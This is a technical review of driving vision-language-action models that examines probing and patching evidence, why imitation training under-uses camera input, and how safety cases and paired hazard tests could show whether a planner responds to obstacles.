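Babu, Coors and colleagues at Bosch probed ORION's internal vectors in *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026). ORION is well suited to this because its language model influences the path only through one vector of 4,096 numbers, the planning token. The language model updates this token in 32 layers, and a separate decoder turns the final version into a path.

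Babu and colleagues tested the planning token after every layer. They trained a simple probe to identify from the token which of six navigation commands, such as a turn, applied to the scene. They also fed each version of the token to ORION's own path decoder, without retraining it, and measured how far the resulting path was from the recorded one.

The probe was right 16.7 percent of the time before the first layer, as expected by chance, and 97.7 percent of the time after it. The path error, however, started at 6.23 metres, rose after the first layer, and reached its minimum of 2.11 metres only after the last.

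The network may still work out much of the path before the final layer. The decoder was trained on final-layer tokens, so it may be unable to use the same information in another form. On a separate set of scenes, the first-layer token gave an error of 8.51 metres. A small trained converter reduced this to 3.47 metres, and a larger one that used every token from the first layer reduced it to 2.98, compared with 2.17 for the final layer. Most of the information was therefore available early. The larger converter did almost as well with only the visual tokens (3.13 metres) but much worse with only the text tokens (5.73).

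ORION doesn't receive the command as text, and an image of a junction rarely shows which way the route goes. But the 97.7 percent figure is probably too high, because Babu and colleagues split the data by individual frame. Frames from the same drive could be in both the training and test sets, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise the drive.

Probe scores can also be high simply because some answers are common. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), probes predicted relations between objects with over 90 percent accuracy from most layers of OpenVLA, a robot model. Most of those relations hardly changed across the tasks, so a probe that always gave the most common answer for each relation would also have scored well.

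### Why decodable does not mean used

Even a perfect probe score can't show that the path depends on the information. Suppose the network stores a scene as a vector $z$, the probe reads $u^\top z$, and the decoder computes the planned speed as $w^\top z$. If the information changes by an amount $\varepsilon$ along the probe's direction, so that $z$ becomes $z + \varepsilon u$, the two outputs change by

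$$\text{probe: } \varepsilon\, u^\top u, \qquad \text{speed: } \varepsilon\, w^\top u$$

If $u$ and $w$ are at right angles, $w^\top u$ is zero, so the speed doesn't depend on the information even though the probe reads it perfectly. The same can happen in real decoders, though they are more complicated.

ORION's decoder, for example, produces a separate path for each navigation command, and the evaluation software uses the true command to select one. The selected path could fit the command even if the decoder never used the command information in the planning token. In a more dangerous case, Alpamayo 1.5 often hit obstacles that Cercola and colleagues could detect with a probe.

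A poor reading doesn't make a layer unimportant, either. ORION's path error jumps at layers 29 to 31, near the end of the network, and then falls again. When Babu and colleagues removed the layer that looked worst on its own, the error of the final path rose by 27 percent. Removing eight other layers that barely changed the token's direction raised the error by about 5 percent.

Which layer is easiest to read also depends on the model and the information sought. *Scene-Adaptive Readout and Decoding in Diffusion Driving VLAs* (2026) found that the best layer for planning varies from scene to scene. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), probes read the car's own future motion better from a later layer and the surrounding vehicles better from an earlier one. *ProbeAct* (2026) found that object positions were easiest to read from the early and middle layers of a robot model.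 Object-level information may fade as a network computes its action, or it may just become harder for a simple probe to read.

No published study appears to have probed pixel-, object- and scene-level information in the same driving VLA. The closest study, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), covers vision-language models that don't plan a path. Probing all three in one driving VLA would show where in the network each kind of information remains, but not which kind determines the path.

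### Changing the signal inside the network

To test whether a model uses an internal signal, an experimenter has to change the signal and observe the output. One way to do this is activation patching, which Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied to two robot-arm models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* They ran each model once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one, then repeated the altered run with one layer's vectors copied in from the correct run. If the output moves back towards the correct action, those vectors contain information that the action depends on.

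In one of the models, GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction such as "left" changed the internal vectors relatively little but had some of the largest effects on the action. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to its importance, as Panda and colleagues' comparison of erased objects had also suggested.

Patching every layer separately is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects from gradients. The estimates closely matched the actual patching results for GR00T N1.7 but not for $\pi_{0.5}$. GradCAM also uses gradients, so its maps could likewise be reliable for one driving model and misleading for another.

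Patching a whole layer changes many pieces of information at once, and sparse autoencoders can help separate them. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains that these autoencoders rewrite a vector $x$ as $x \approx Dz$, where $z$ has more entries than $x$ but only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable concept. Gagvani and colleagues use the same kind of tool because captions and other extra outputs don't identify the features a planner uses. However, if an entry is active whenever a van blocks the lane, it is only a probe, which shows that the information is present but not that the planner uses it. Testing that requires switching the entry off and checking whether the car stops braking.

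For a driving VLA, patching could compare the three levels. The experimenter would run the model on the original junction scene and on three altered versions, one with a darker image, one with the van erased, and one with a different arrow painted on the car's lane. Copying one layer's vectors from each altered run into the original run would show which changes affect the planned path through that layer. The copied vectors should come from scenes the model handles correctly, because a model that drives through the van's position whether or not the van is there has no correct response to transfer.

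## Why does training produce uneven grounding, and what changes it?

Driving VLAs learn mainly by imitation. For each recorded moment, training adjusts the network so that its path comes closer to the human driver's, but does not require the path to depend on the camera images. Park and Shim argue that training this way discourages such dependence, because in most recorded moments the images add little information beyond ego status and the route command.

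### A default path and a rare correction

Their argument splits the human path into three parts:

$$T = T_0(E, C) + I \cdot \Delta(V, E, C) + \xi$$

$T_0$ is a default path that depends only on the ego status $E$ and the command $C$, such as continuing along the lane at the current speed. $\Delta$ is a correction that also requires the visual input $V$, such as braking for a van at the junction. $I$ is 1 when the path needs a correction and 0 otherwise, and $\xi$ is random variation in human driving.

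If a share $\varepsilon$ of all moments need a correction, the average squared error in training is a weighted mix of the error in moments without a correction, $L_0$, and the error in moments with one, $L_1$:

$$L = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_0 + \varepsilon\,L_1$$

Park and Shim then split the model's own output. For a given ego status and command, $\bar{f}$ is its average plan over all the images that need no correction, and $\tilde{f}$ is the amount by which a particular image shifts the plan away from that average. The error in moments without a correction becomes

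$$L_0 = \lVert T_0 - \bar{f} \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde{f} \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \xi \rVert^2$$

The first term is the distance between the average plan and the default path, and the last is noise that no model can remove. The middle term matters most because the right path in these moments does not depend on the image, so any shift the image causes adds to the error. Only $L_1$ rewards the model for using the image, and it has a small weight.

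Suppose that 2 percent of moments need a correction of 3 metres. A model that ignores its images misses every correction, which adds $0.02 \cdot 3^2 = 0.18$ square metres to its mean squared error. A second model makes every correction perfectly, but irrelevant image details move its path by half a metre in the other 98 percent of moments, which adds $0.98 \cdot 0.5^2 = 0.245$ square metres. Training on this error therefore favours the first model, even though it misses corrections needed to avoid a collision, such as steering around a van.

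The derivation assumes squared error. Models that output their path as text train on the probability of each correct token instead, but a similar trade-off should apply to them.

### Is it optimal to ignore the camera?

Park and Shim call blind planning a "loss-optimal shortcut", a stronger claim than their derivation supports. Predicting the average human path given *all* the inputs minimises squared error. If the image shows whether a correction is necessary, that prediction is $T_0$ in the 98 percent of moments that need no correction and $T_0 + \Delta$ in the 2 percent that do. Apart from noise, its error is zero, compared with 0.18 for the blind model. The middle term adds nothing to this error, because it only penalises shifts in moments that need no correction.

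Even a poor visual signal is worth using. Suppose the network has an estimate of the necessary correction that is off by a random half metre in every moment, and it applies a fraction $k$ of that estimate. Its average error is

$$L(k) = 0.18\,(1-k)^2 + 0.25\,k^2$$

which is lowest at $k = 0.18/(0.18+0.25) \approx 0.42$. This network would make 42 percent of each correction, for an error of about 0.10 square metres. If only 0.2 percent of moments needed a correction, the best fraction would fall to 7 percent. A weak response to obstacles is therefore easier to explain in this way than no response at all, and weak responses are what most of the tests with inserted objects found.

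However, a neural network can do more than scale its estimate. If it ignored estimated corrections below 2 metres and acted on the larger ones, its error would be about 0.01 square metres, assuming the random errors follow a normal distribution. Training therefore rewards using the image even in this example.

The remaining part of the argument is that the correction is hard to learn from limited data. The network starts with no estimate of it and has to discover which visual patterns call for one from few examples. In *PixelPilot*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a driving VLA on 28,100 samples from nuScenes. If 2 percent of those called for a correction, the network would have about 560 examples. Samples are half a second apart, so several of the 560 would show the same event, and together they would have to cover vans, pedestrians, traffic lights and everything else a driver reacts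 to. Ego status and the command, by comparison, help in nearly every sample.

The size of $\varepsilon$ is unknown. Park and Shim estimate it at 10 to 30 percent by counting the nuScenes samples in which constant motion is a bad guess. The upper figure follows from their decision to label the worst 30 percent as vision-critical. It also overestimates $\varepsilon$, because a blind model can do much better than constant motion and only the first moments of a driver's response require the image.

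Their own results don't follow the predicted pattern either. If visual variation reduces accuracy in easy moments and improves it in hard ones, a model with cameras should do slightly worse than one without them in the easy moments and better in the hard ones. OpenDriveVLA does the reverse. On the easiest samples, it is 2.4 centimetres more accurate than the variant trained without images, but on the supposedly vision-critical ones it is 5.8 centimetres less accurate, though the split may not identify the moments when vision matters.

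A fairer test would be to train copies of one model on datasets that differ only in how often an obstacle forces the driver to react, and then insert obstacles into new scenes. If this account is right, copies trained on a larger share of such moments should respond more strongly to the inserted obstacles.

### Why would the neglect be uneven?

Because the derivation treats the image as a single input, it could explain why a model makes little use of camera input in general, but it cannot explain differences in the model's reliance on pixels, objects and scenes.

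The same reasoning applies to each kind of information separately. Almost every bend requires a path that ego status cannot fully predict, so information about road layout reduces the training error in many samples, whereas information about a stopped van reduces it in very few. We would then expect a model to use its cameras to follow the road but make little use of them for obstacles, as the results for AutoVLA and MemoryDrivoR suggested. This still gives no reason to expect the model to rely on brightness or texture.

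Older research on imitation learning offers another explanation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so it predicts braking very well in the recordings, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes. Hiding the dashboard would improve its driving, even though its predictions on the recordings would get worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen.

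Codevilla, Santana and colleagues found something similar in simulated driving (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). Some of their cars stopped and never set off again, because in the training data a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later.

In a driving VLA, the measured deceleration can have the same role as the dashboard light. The car slows because the driver has seen the van, but for the network the deceleration is simply the input that best predicts a stop. Song and colleagues' probes fit this explanation, since their model followed a falsified motion history even when the images contradicted it. The probes show which input the path follows after training, but not whether a confusion of cause and effect produced this reliance. To test that, one could train the same model with and without the acceleration reading and compare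 how early each version brakes in closed loop.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People classified these pictures by shape about 96 percent of the time, while a standard image classifier did so about 22 percent of the time. When the researchers retrained the classifier on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the answer, it classified by shape about 81 percent of the time. Its preference for texture therefore depended heavily on the training data.

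This comes closer to explaining a reliance on pixel-level information, but those classifiers were much simpler than a driving VLA and did not plan anything. Wang and colleagues extended the idea to driving with restyled road scenes, but they tested only three planners, none of which had a language model. An experimenter could apply the original test to a driving VLA by showing it an object with the outline of a van and the surface of asphalt, and then a flat patch of van-like texture on the road. If the model relied on texture, it would brake for the patch.

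### Predicting the next view

Park and Shim's remedy is to give the network a task in which the image matters in every sample. They took the idea from inverse kinematics, which works out the joint movements that will take a robot arm from one position to another. Similarly, they treat the planned path as what connects the present view with the view a few seconds later.

Their model works in two stages. First, a small language model receives the visual tokens from three front cameras, the ego status and the command. It predicts the visual tokens three seconds later (four on NAVSIM) rather than a path. In training, the actual later images provide the target. A separate decoder, the inverse kinematics network, then refines random noise into a path in 50 steps. This decoder receives the current and predicted visual tokens, but not the ego status or the command.

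The first step removes the problem of rare corrections, because using the image lowers the error in every sample. Two cars can travel at the same speed under the same command on different streets, so a network that ignored the present image could at best predict an average future view, and its error would stay as high as the natural variation between streets. The second step is meant to stop the decoder from reading the default path directly from the ego status.

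But a network can get better at predicting the next view without making better use of objects. Most of that view is road, buildings and sky, and the network can predict much of it by carrying over the general look of the present one. Park and Shim shrink each camera image to 288 by 160 pixels, which gives 540 tokens for the three cameras. With a 70-degree field of view, a van 2 metres wide and 2.5 metres high would cover the area of about two tokens from 20 metres away. The van is therefore both rare in the training samples and a tiny part of the image the network has to predict.

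The decoder is also not fully separated from the ego status. The language model computes the predicted tokens from the ego status and the command as well as the image, so these tokens can carry the default path to the decoder. This weakens the argument Park and Shim make that the decoder must use vision because both of its inputs are visual. Some dependence on ego status is unavoidable, because a car's next view depends on its speed.

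### Where does the improvement come from?

Park and Shim's model scores 90.6 on version 2 of NAVSIM, compared with 70.2 for their rebuild of OpenDriveVLA. Both use the same language model, vision encoder, data and training schedule, including a final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage contributes little to the gap, since the new model scores 89.3 without it.

The comparison is well matched, but it still changes several things at once. The rebuild writes its path as text, whereas the new model has a dedicated decoder that refines a path from noise. Park and Shim explain the rebuild's low score by pointing out that stronger rivals use something better than text output. Their new model does too, so the same explanation applies to its advantage over the rebuild. A version with the same decoder and direct access to the ego status would show how much of the gain comes from restricting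 the decoder's inputs.

Results from another planner suggest that the restriction isn't essential for a high score. *ReDrive* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains a planner to predict future views, but it uses the predictions only in training, first to improve the vision encoder and later to refine the path decoder. The path decoder receives the ego status. The planner has no language model, and it scores 90.8 on NAVSIM version 2. In a matched comparison on version 1, learning to predict future views raised the score from 89.2 to 89.9. Training the vision encoder on the driving task instead of freezing it had raised it more, from 85.7 to 89.2. However, a high NAVSIM score is poor evidence of grounding, as MemoryDrivoR showed.

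Park and Shim also removed parts of their model one at a time and measured the average distance from the human path on nuScenes.

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.06 m |
| Language model reproduces the current view instead of the next one | 0.07 m |
| Decoder computes the path directly, without refining it from noise | 0.16 m |
| Small output network on the language model, no separate decoder | 0.31 m |

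The second row fits poorly with the paper's theory that existing models fail because they lack a future view. Replacing the future view with the present one increases the error by only one centimetre. In this version, the decoder receives the current visual tokens and the language model's reproduction of the same moment, neither of which should show whether the car is moving at 5 or 15 metres per second. To plan within 7 centimetres of the human path, the decoder must be getting information about the car's motion from somewhere, most likely through the language model's output.

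Although the average difference is small, a pattern appeared when Park and Shim compared the quarter of samples in which predicting the next view helped most with the quarter in which it did worst. The car was turning about 47 percent faster in the first group. Both groups had an average of 2.01 objects ahead, and the distance to the nearest one hardly differed. So the prediction seems to help with the car's turning and the layout of the road, but there is no sign that it helps with obstacles.

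Within the full model, more accurate predictions of the next view went with slightly less accurate paths, though the correlation was weak. Park and Shim suggest that the decoder uses only the part of the predicted view that matters for the path. This is plausible, but it leaves unclear what that part contains.

Park and Shim's strongest evidence of better grounding is still the pasted vehicle, which shortened their model's path far more than those of existing models. They report that test only for the finished model, so it isn't known whether the future view, the restricted decoder or something else caused the larger response. The new model was no better at answering questions about nuScenes images. It got 56.4 percent right, against 58.4 for OpenDriveVLA, and did worse at counting and identifying objects. Park and Shim attribute this to OpenDriveVLA's vision encoder, which is built around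 detected road users.

### An error of six centimetres

The nuScenes error of 0.06 metres needs a closer look. Impromptu-VLA, one of the most accurate rivals, has an error of 0.30 metres, and human driving isn't perfectly predictable. Measured at exactly three seconds, the new model's plan is 0.25 metres from the human driver's position. A constant difference in acceleration of 0.06 metres per second squared would produce that distance:

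$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0.056 \cdot 3^2 \approx 0.25$$

The model would thus have to predict how the driver uses the pedals over the next three seconds almost exactly.

Another analysis in the same paper gives a much larger error. Researchers average displacement error on nuScenes in two ways, either over all time points up to one, two and three seconds or only at those three moments. Park and Shim's model has an error of 0.06 metres by the first method and 0.13 metres by the second. In their appendix, they also measure the error at the three moments for 5,869 of the 6,019 validation samples, sorted into four groups by how well the model predicted the next view. The group averages work out at 0.66 metres overall.

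The 150 missing samples cannot explain the difference, because their errors would have to be negative. If 0.66 is the right figure, the model is about as accurate as the OpenDriveVLA version of the same size, whose error is 0.68 metres by the same measure. Park and Shim give no reason for the discrepancy.

One possible cause of a very low error is that information about the future reaches the model during testing. In training, the real later images supply the target for the predicted view. If their tokens also entered the decoder at test time, the model would only have to measure how far the car had moved between two images. The paper describes the decoder as working from the language model's predictions, which would be legitimate. Its appendix shows a prompt format with a slot for the planned trajectory in the user's message and slots for the next view in the model's reply. It does not specify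 what fills these slots during testing, so we can't tell from it whether there is a leak.

The ablations don't point clearly to either kind of leak. If the trajectory slot contained the human path, the small output network in the last row of the table should have recovered it, but its error was 0.31 metres. If the real future view filled the other slots, the version that reproduces the current view should have lost the advantage, but its error was only 0.07 metres. Deleting every frame after the present moment from the test recordings and rerunning the model could settle the matter. Until then, the low error is not good evidence that the model sees better. The NAVSIM scores are less suspicious because other planners achieve similar ones.

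### Planning on the image itself

Tang and colleagues attribute the neglect of images to the fact that a driving VLA normally has to output positions in metres. Converting a flat picture into metres depends on the camera's lens and its position on the car. Ego status is already in metres and seconds, so extrapolating from it is easier. Their model, PixelPilot, instead plans the path in image coordinates. It outputs bounding boxes around the objects it detects, reasons about the objects by referring to those boxes, chooses a manoeuvre such as slowing down, and marks the path as a series of points. A fixed calculation then converts the points into metres, assuming that the road ahead is flat.

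On a flat road, a point $x$ metres ahead appears

$$y = \frac{f h}{x}$$

pixels below the horizon, where $h$ is the height of the camera and $f$ its focal length in pixels. With a camera 1.5 metres up and a focal length of 1,250 pixels, points at 10, 20 and 30 metres appear about 188, 94 and 63 pixels below the horizon. Tang and colleagues argue that a speed reading can't simply become a distance in pixels, because the model also has to judge depth.

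That makes the shortcut harder to learn but still possible. For any one camera on a flat road, the formula is fixed, so a network could learn it and apply it to the speed reading regardless of the image. PixelPilot trains on nuScenes and Waymo recordings, whose cameras differ, so it would have to learn more than one version of the formula.

PixelPilot's error on nuScenes is 0.30 metres, no better than Impromptu-VLA's. Its driving score on Bench2Drive is 79.14, slightly above AutoVLA's 78.84. These scores don't measure grounding, but Tang and colleagues also tested how much the models depend on each input. The table shows the average distance from the human path when a model has both inputs or only one.

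| Model | Both | Images only | Ego status only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive | 0.33 m | 1.98 m | 0.36 m |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.30 m | 2.39 m | 0.36 m |
| PixelPilot | 0.30 m | 0.71 m | 0.90 m |

Removing the images adds 6 centimetres to Impromptu-VLA's error and 60 to PixelPilot's. The first increase is similar to the small one that He and colleagues measured. PixelPilot's accuracy depends much more on having an image, though part of its increase may arise because it has to output bounding boxes before it plans. Without an image, those boxes are guesses that could introduce errors into the rest of the answer.

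The error with images alone is surprisingly low. Still images show little about speed, yet an error of 0.71 metres over three seconds implies a speed error of less than 1 metre per second. The network may have learned how fast people usually drive on each kind of road, or some other input may still have contained information about the car's speed.

Removing a whole input tests sensitivity to images in general. It cannot show whether PixelPilot brakes for a van and would drive on if the van were gone. Path error rose from 0.30 to 0.41 metres when Tang and colleagues stopped rewarding accurate bounding boxes, which is some indirect evidence that objects matter. But learning to draw accurate boxes could improve the vision encoder in general, including its representation of the road.

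### Writing the evidence into the reasoning

In *GRAVA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to connect the car's path to particular objects through the model's written reasoning. The model first identifies the relevant objects and gives each a bounding box and physical details, for example that a vehicle has stopped 15 metres ahead in the same lane. It then works out what each object requires of the car and combines these requirements into a decision. Directly after the decision, in the same text, it writes the action as one of four types of motion (stopping, crawling, turning or cruising) and a few numbers, which a fixed formula converts into a four-second path.

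Liu and colleagues create training examples by starting from the path the human driver took and working back to the objects that could explain it. This teaches the model to mention objects that plausibly mattered and leave out the rest. An explanation written afterwards can still be wrong, for example if the driver slowed for something the camera didn't show. The model also learns from 2.2 million questions and answers about the same objects and decisions, whereas driving training seems to have made several other models worse at causal questions.

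A later stage of reinforcement learning addresses the shortage of informative moments. Liu and colleagues have the model attempt each scene several times and keep the scenes in which its usual answer scores badly and its attempts are a mix of successes and failures. This removes scenes in which any reasonable path would work. It should raise $\varepsilon$ in Park and Shim's formula, although a model can also fail a scene because of the road layout. Reinforcement learning increased the NAVSIM-v1 score from 82.10 to 90.48.

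Liu and colleagues report a more relevant measure from their own collection of unusual scenes, which includes blocked routes and hazards on the road. Each key object has a label for whether the car may pass it or must wait behind it, and "key-object compliance" is the share of these requirements that the path meets. The driving score in the last column combines compliance, progress and comfort, and is zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable space.

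| Version | Key-object compliance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 77.4 | 74.8 |
| Coarse reasoning | 80.6 | 77.9 |
| Objects identified, no reasoning about their effects | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Full reasoning, no reinforcement learning | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| Full reasoning | 92.3 | 90.1 |

Compliance is a closer measure of grounding than an overall driving score, because a model that stopped for everything would fail whenever it should have driven past. Reasoning about objects, beyond identifying them, adds 4.4 points, so the model may use some scene-level information. However, the test doesn't include a version of each scene with the object removed. The model also receives the ego status, and in a recorded scene the car's speed may already reflect the driver's decision.

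In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether the path depends on the reasoning. For the same images, they replaced reasoning that had led to a bad path with reasoning that had led to a good one, and the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.438 to 0.823. So the path depends strongly on the text, unlike in Song and colleagues' models. This dependence helps only if the text describes the scene correctly. On questions that ask the model to identify the critical object, GRAVA scores 5.69 out of 10, far above the 1.32 of the model it started from, but too low to assume that the text is right.

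The model also plans better when its reasoning mentions more distances and speeds. Among several attempts at the same scene, those with the most of these numbers scored 0.862 on average, and those with the fewest scored 0.818. Liu and colleagues counted the numbers but did not check whether they were correct. Changing a true distance of 15 metres to 40 in the text, and separately moving the vehicle in the image, would show whether the planned path follows the text or the image.

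This written evidence takes time to produce. PixelPilot takes 0.33 seconds per plan with its full reasoning and 0.23 without. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) describes another system of this kind, GroundAct, whose grounding steps increase the time per plan from 0.88 to 1.10 seconds on a data-centre processor. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 11 metres before that plan is ready, including 2.2 metres during the time added by the grounding steps.

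## What does uneven grounding mean for safety assurance?

To put a driving model on public roads, a manufacturer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. The form of that argument is still unsettled for driving VLAs. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops a safety case for SimLingo, because templates for earlier machine-learned systems apply poorly to models that take instructions in words.

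The central claim has to be roughly that, in the stated operating conditions, the car responds to every hazard it must respond to. At the junction, it must respond to the white van in the lane but not to the parked car on the shoulder. Testing cannot establish that the car responds to every such hazard, so in practice the argument is that it misses few enough of them.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to cars. The method also includes "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt an argument even if its evidence is true. Uneven grounding is a defeater for many driving tests. For example, a planned stop at the junction is weak evidence of how the model responds to vans if the ego status already showed the human driver braking.

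### Where the usual evidence falls short

Low path error is the most common evidence in research papers, but planners trained without images have also achieved it. Recorded drives also contain few moments that could expose the problem. Cercola and colleagues searched NVIDIA's test recordings for moments when the car was moving at 4 metres per second or more with a stationary object 8 to 45 metres ahead in its corridor. They selected 273, but most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required the car to brake. Only 2.5 percent of Alpamayo 1.5's plans ran into the object, compared with 58.1 percent in simulated scenes with an obstacle in the lane. An assessor with only the recorded drives would have no reason to expect such a high collision rate in the simulated scenes.

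Noise and weather tests have a different weakness, because a model that ignores the camera passes them perfectly. A good result is informative only if earlier tests have shown that the model responds to hazards in clear images.

Written explanations can be just as misleading. In a survey in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2026) count step-by-step reasoning among the safety guardrails for driving VLAs. But when Cercola and colleagues simulated a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, while the length of the planned path changed by only 0.41 metres. Anyone who read only the explanations would think that the model had become far more cautious. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the text, because turning the vehicle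 changes the image as well.

### Testing in pairs

A better test edits the scene in a way that determines how the path should change, if at all. Each edit that should change the path needs to be paired with a similar one that should not. The table gives examples for the junction, starting from a green light, an empty lane and a speed of 10 metres per second.

| Level | The car should still drive on | The car should respond |
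|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Darken the image slightly, with everything still visible | Thicken the fog until it hides the road ahead: slow down |
| Object | Put the van on the right shoulder | Put the same van in the lane: stop before it or steer clear |
| Scene | Turn red a light that controls only the turning lane | Turn the car's own light red: stop at the line |

A model should pass a pair only if it gets both halves right. Suppose a model ignores where the van is and brakes at random in 90 percent of scenes. It would pass 90 percent of the tests with the van in the lane, which looks respectable. If it brakes with probability $b$ in every scene, its chance of passing a pair is

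$$b(1-b) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

At 90 percent, that is only 9 percent of pairs. No value of $b$ gets such a model past a quarter of them.

Testers need to set a pass mark for each half beforehand. When the van is in the lane, the car has to stop short of it or pass it with enough room. If the car does not steer, stopping from 20 metres away means braking at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. When the van is on the shoulder, the path may move only about as much as it does between two runs of the same scene with different random seeds.

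The closest existing example is a closed-loop test by Cercola and colleagues, who used 38 reconstructed drives with another car ahead in the same lane. They ran each drive twice, once with the lead car moving as it had in the recording and once with it stopped at a place it had been in the recording. They did not insert or reposition a vehicle, so unrealistic editing is unlikely to explain the results. Alpamayo 1.5 never touched the lead car when that car kept going, but hit it in 16 of the 38 runs in which it stopped.

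In 24 of those scenes, the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car. It slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the other run, but still hit the car in 13 of the 24. A test that checked only whether the speed changed in the right direction could have passed this model.

The results also show why testers should choose in advance which scenes to count. The collision rate is 42 percent over all 38 scenes and 54 percent over the 24 that remain after Cercola and colleagues excluded scenes where the car's original path would have missed the stopped car or never reached it. The 14 excluded scenes evidently include three collisions.

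An earlier version of the test placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead, which left enough room to stop gently. Front collisions rose from about a quarter of 24 runs in the unedited scenes to about four-fifths with the car inserted. Without the unedited runs for comparison, the inserted car would have seemed to cause all of the collisions. Cercola and colleagues also reran the unedited scenes to check that ordinary variation between runs could not explain the increase.

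The harmless half of each pair matters just as much. VaVAM, a model that plans from video without ego status, had no collisions with obstacles in one test that fed it the same frame repeatedly instead of a moving scene, because its planned paths had become too short to reach them. A paired test would reveal this problem, since the car would also fail to drive on when the road was clear.

The car's motion before the test must not reveal the correct response. The car should enter both halves of the test at the same steady speed, with no trace of a human driver's braking. Testers should also check that the hazard is visible in the images, for example by running an ordinary object detector on them, as Theodoridis and colleagues did. Otherwise, the model may fail to respond only because the edit hid the hazard.

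### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose a model responds correctly in $n$ independent tests of hazards it must respond to. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. For a miss rate of 1 percent and 300 tests, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

A model that missed at least 1 percent of hazards would get through 300 tests without a miss less than 5 percent of the time. A clean record over 300 tests therefore supports a miss rate below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. More generally, the upper limit on the miss rate after $n$ tests without a miss is roughly $3/n$. If the model misses one hazard, supporting the same 1 percent claim takes 473 tests.

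Small studies support much weaker claims. Cercola and colleagues prevented every collision in their 24 must-brake scenes by steering the path decoder from outside, but that result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 12 percent.

Whether 1 percent is low enough depends on how often the car meets a hazard. Suppose it has to brake for a stationary obstacle once every 1,000 kilometres, and every miss causes a serious collision. A miss rate of 1 percent would then mean one such collision every 100,000 kilometres. A US benchmark that Tesla uses is about 0.7 million miles, or 1.1 million kilometres, per major collision. Matching it would require a miss rate below 0.09 percent, and showing that would take about 3,400 tests without a miss. Most misses would probably be less serious than assumed here, but 300 tests would still be only a start.

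The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Thirty runs at the same junction, with small changes to the van's position, will tend to have similar results. If each site contributes $m$ tests and $\rho$ is the correlation between results at the same site, the effective number of tests is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If results at the same site have a correlation of 0.5, 300 tests at ten sites give only about as much information as 19 independent tests. With no misses, they would then support a miss rate below roughly 14 percent instead of 1 percent. The 144 simulated hazard scenes behind the 58.1 percent figure come from just six sites, so Cercola and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals over sites.

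Even with perfect independence, the result covers only the kinds of hazard in the sample. Suppose the tests represent 95 percent of the hazards a car will meet, and nothing is known about its response to the other 5 percent. The highest miss rate consistent with the evidence is then

$$0.95 \cdot 0.01 + 0.05 \cdot 1 \approx 6\%$$

The unsampled hazards account for most of that figure. More tests of the same kind would reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged.

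Tests can miss dangerous failures, particularly when a model relies on shortcuts. Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner swerved for traffic cones wherever they stood. It could pass hundreds of tests at ordinary construction sites and still drive at a warning sign with no cones behind it. The tests would fairly sample the construction sites the testers imagined, but not the ways the shortcut can fail.

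A random sample of real driving would contain almost no useful cases, although it would solve the sampling problem in principle. Using a strict filter, Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in nuScenes in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. Testers therefore have to construct most hazards themselves, so the miss rate they measure applies to their mix of hazards, not the mix on the road. They can also search for failures by varying whatever a shortcut might depend on. This is probably the better way to find an unknown weakness, but the failure rate in such a search does not estimate how often the car will fail in traffic.

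### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262, the older standard for safety in vehicle electronics, mainly concerns malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. But a driving model can run into a van that is visible to its cameras even when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers this kind of risk, which comes from limitations in perception, decision-making or specification, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

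According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO 21448 requires developers to show through tests and analysis that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous, and developers look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour.

A developer who classifies a missed van as a perception failure would naturally improve the vision encoder, but that might change little in a model like Alpamayo 1.5, which already encodes the obstacle. The failure is easier to locate in a conventional system, because an assessor can test the object detector and the planner separately. An end-to-end model has no such boundary, so the assessor has to use edits and probes instead.

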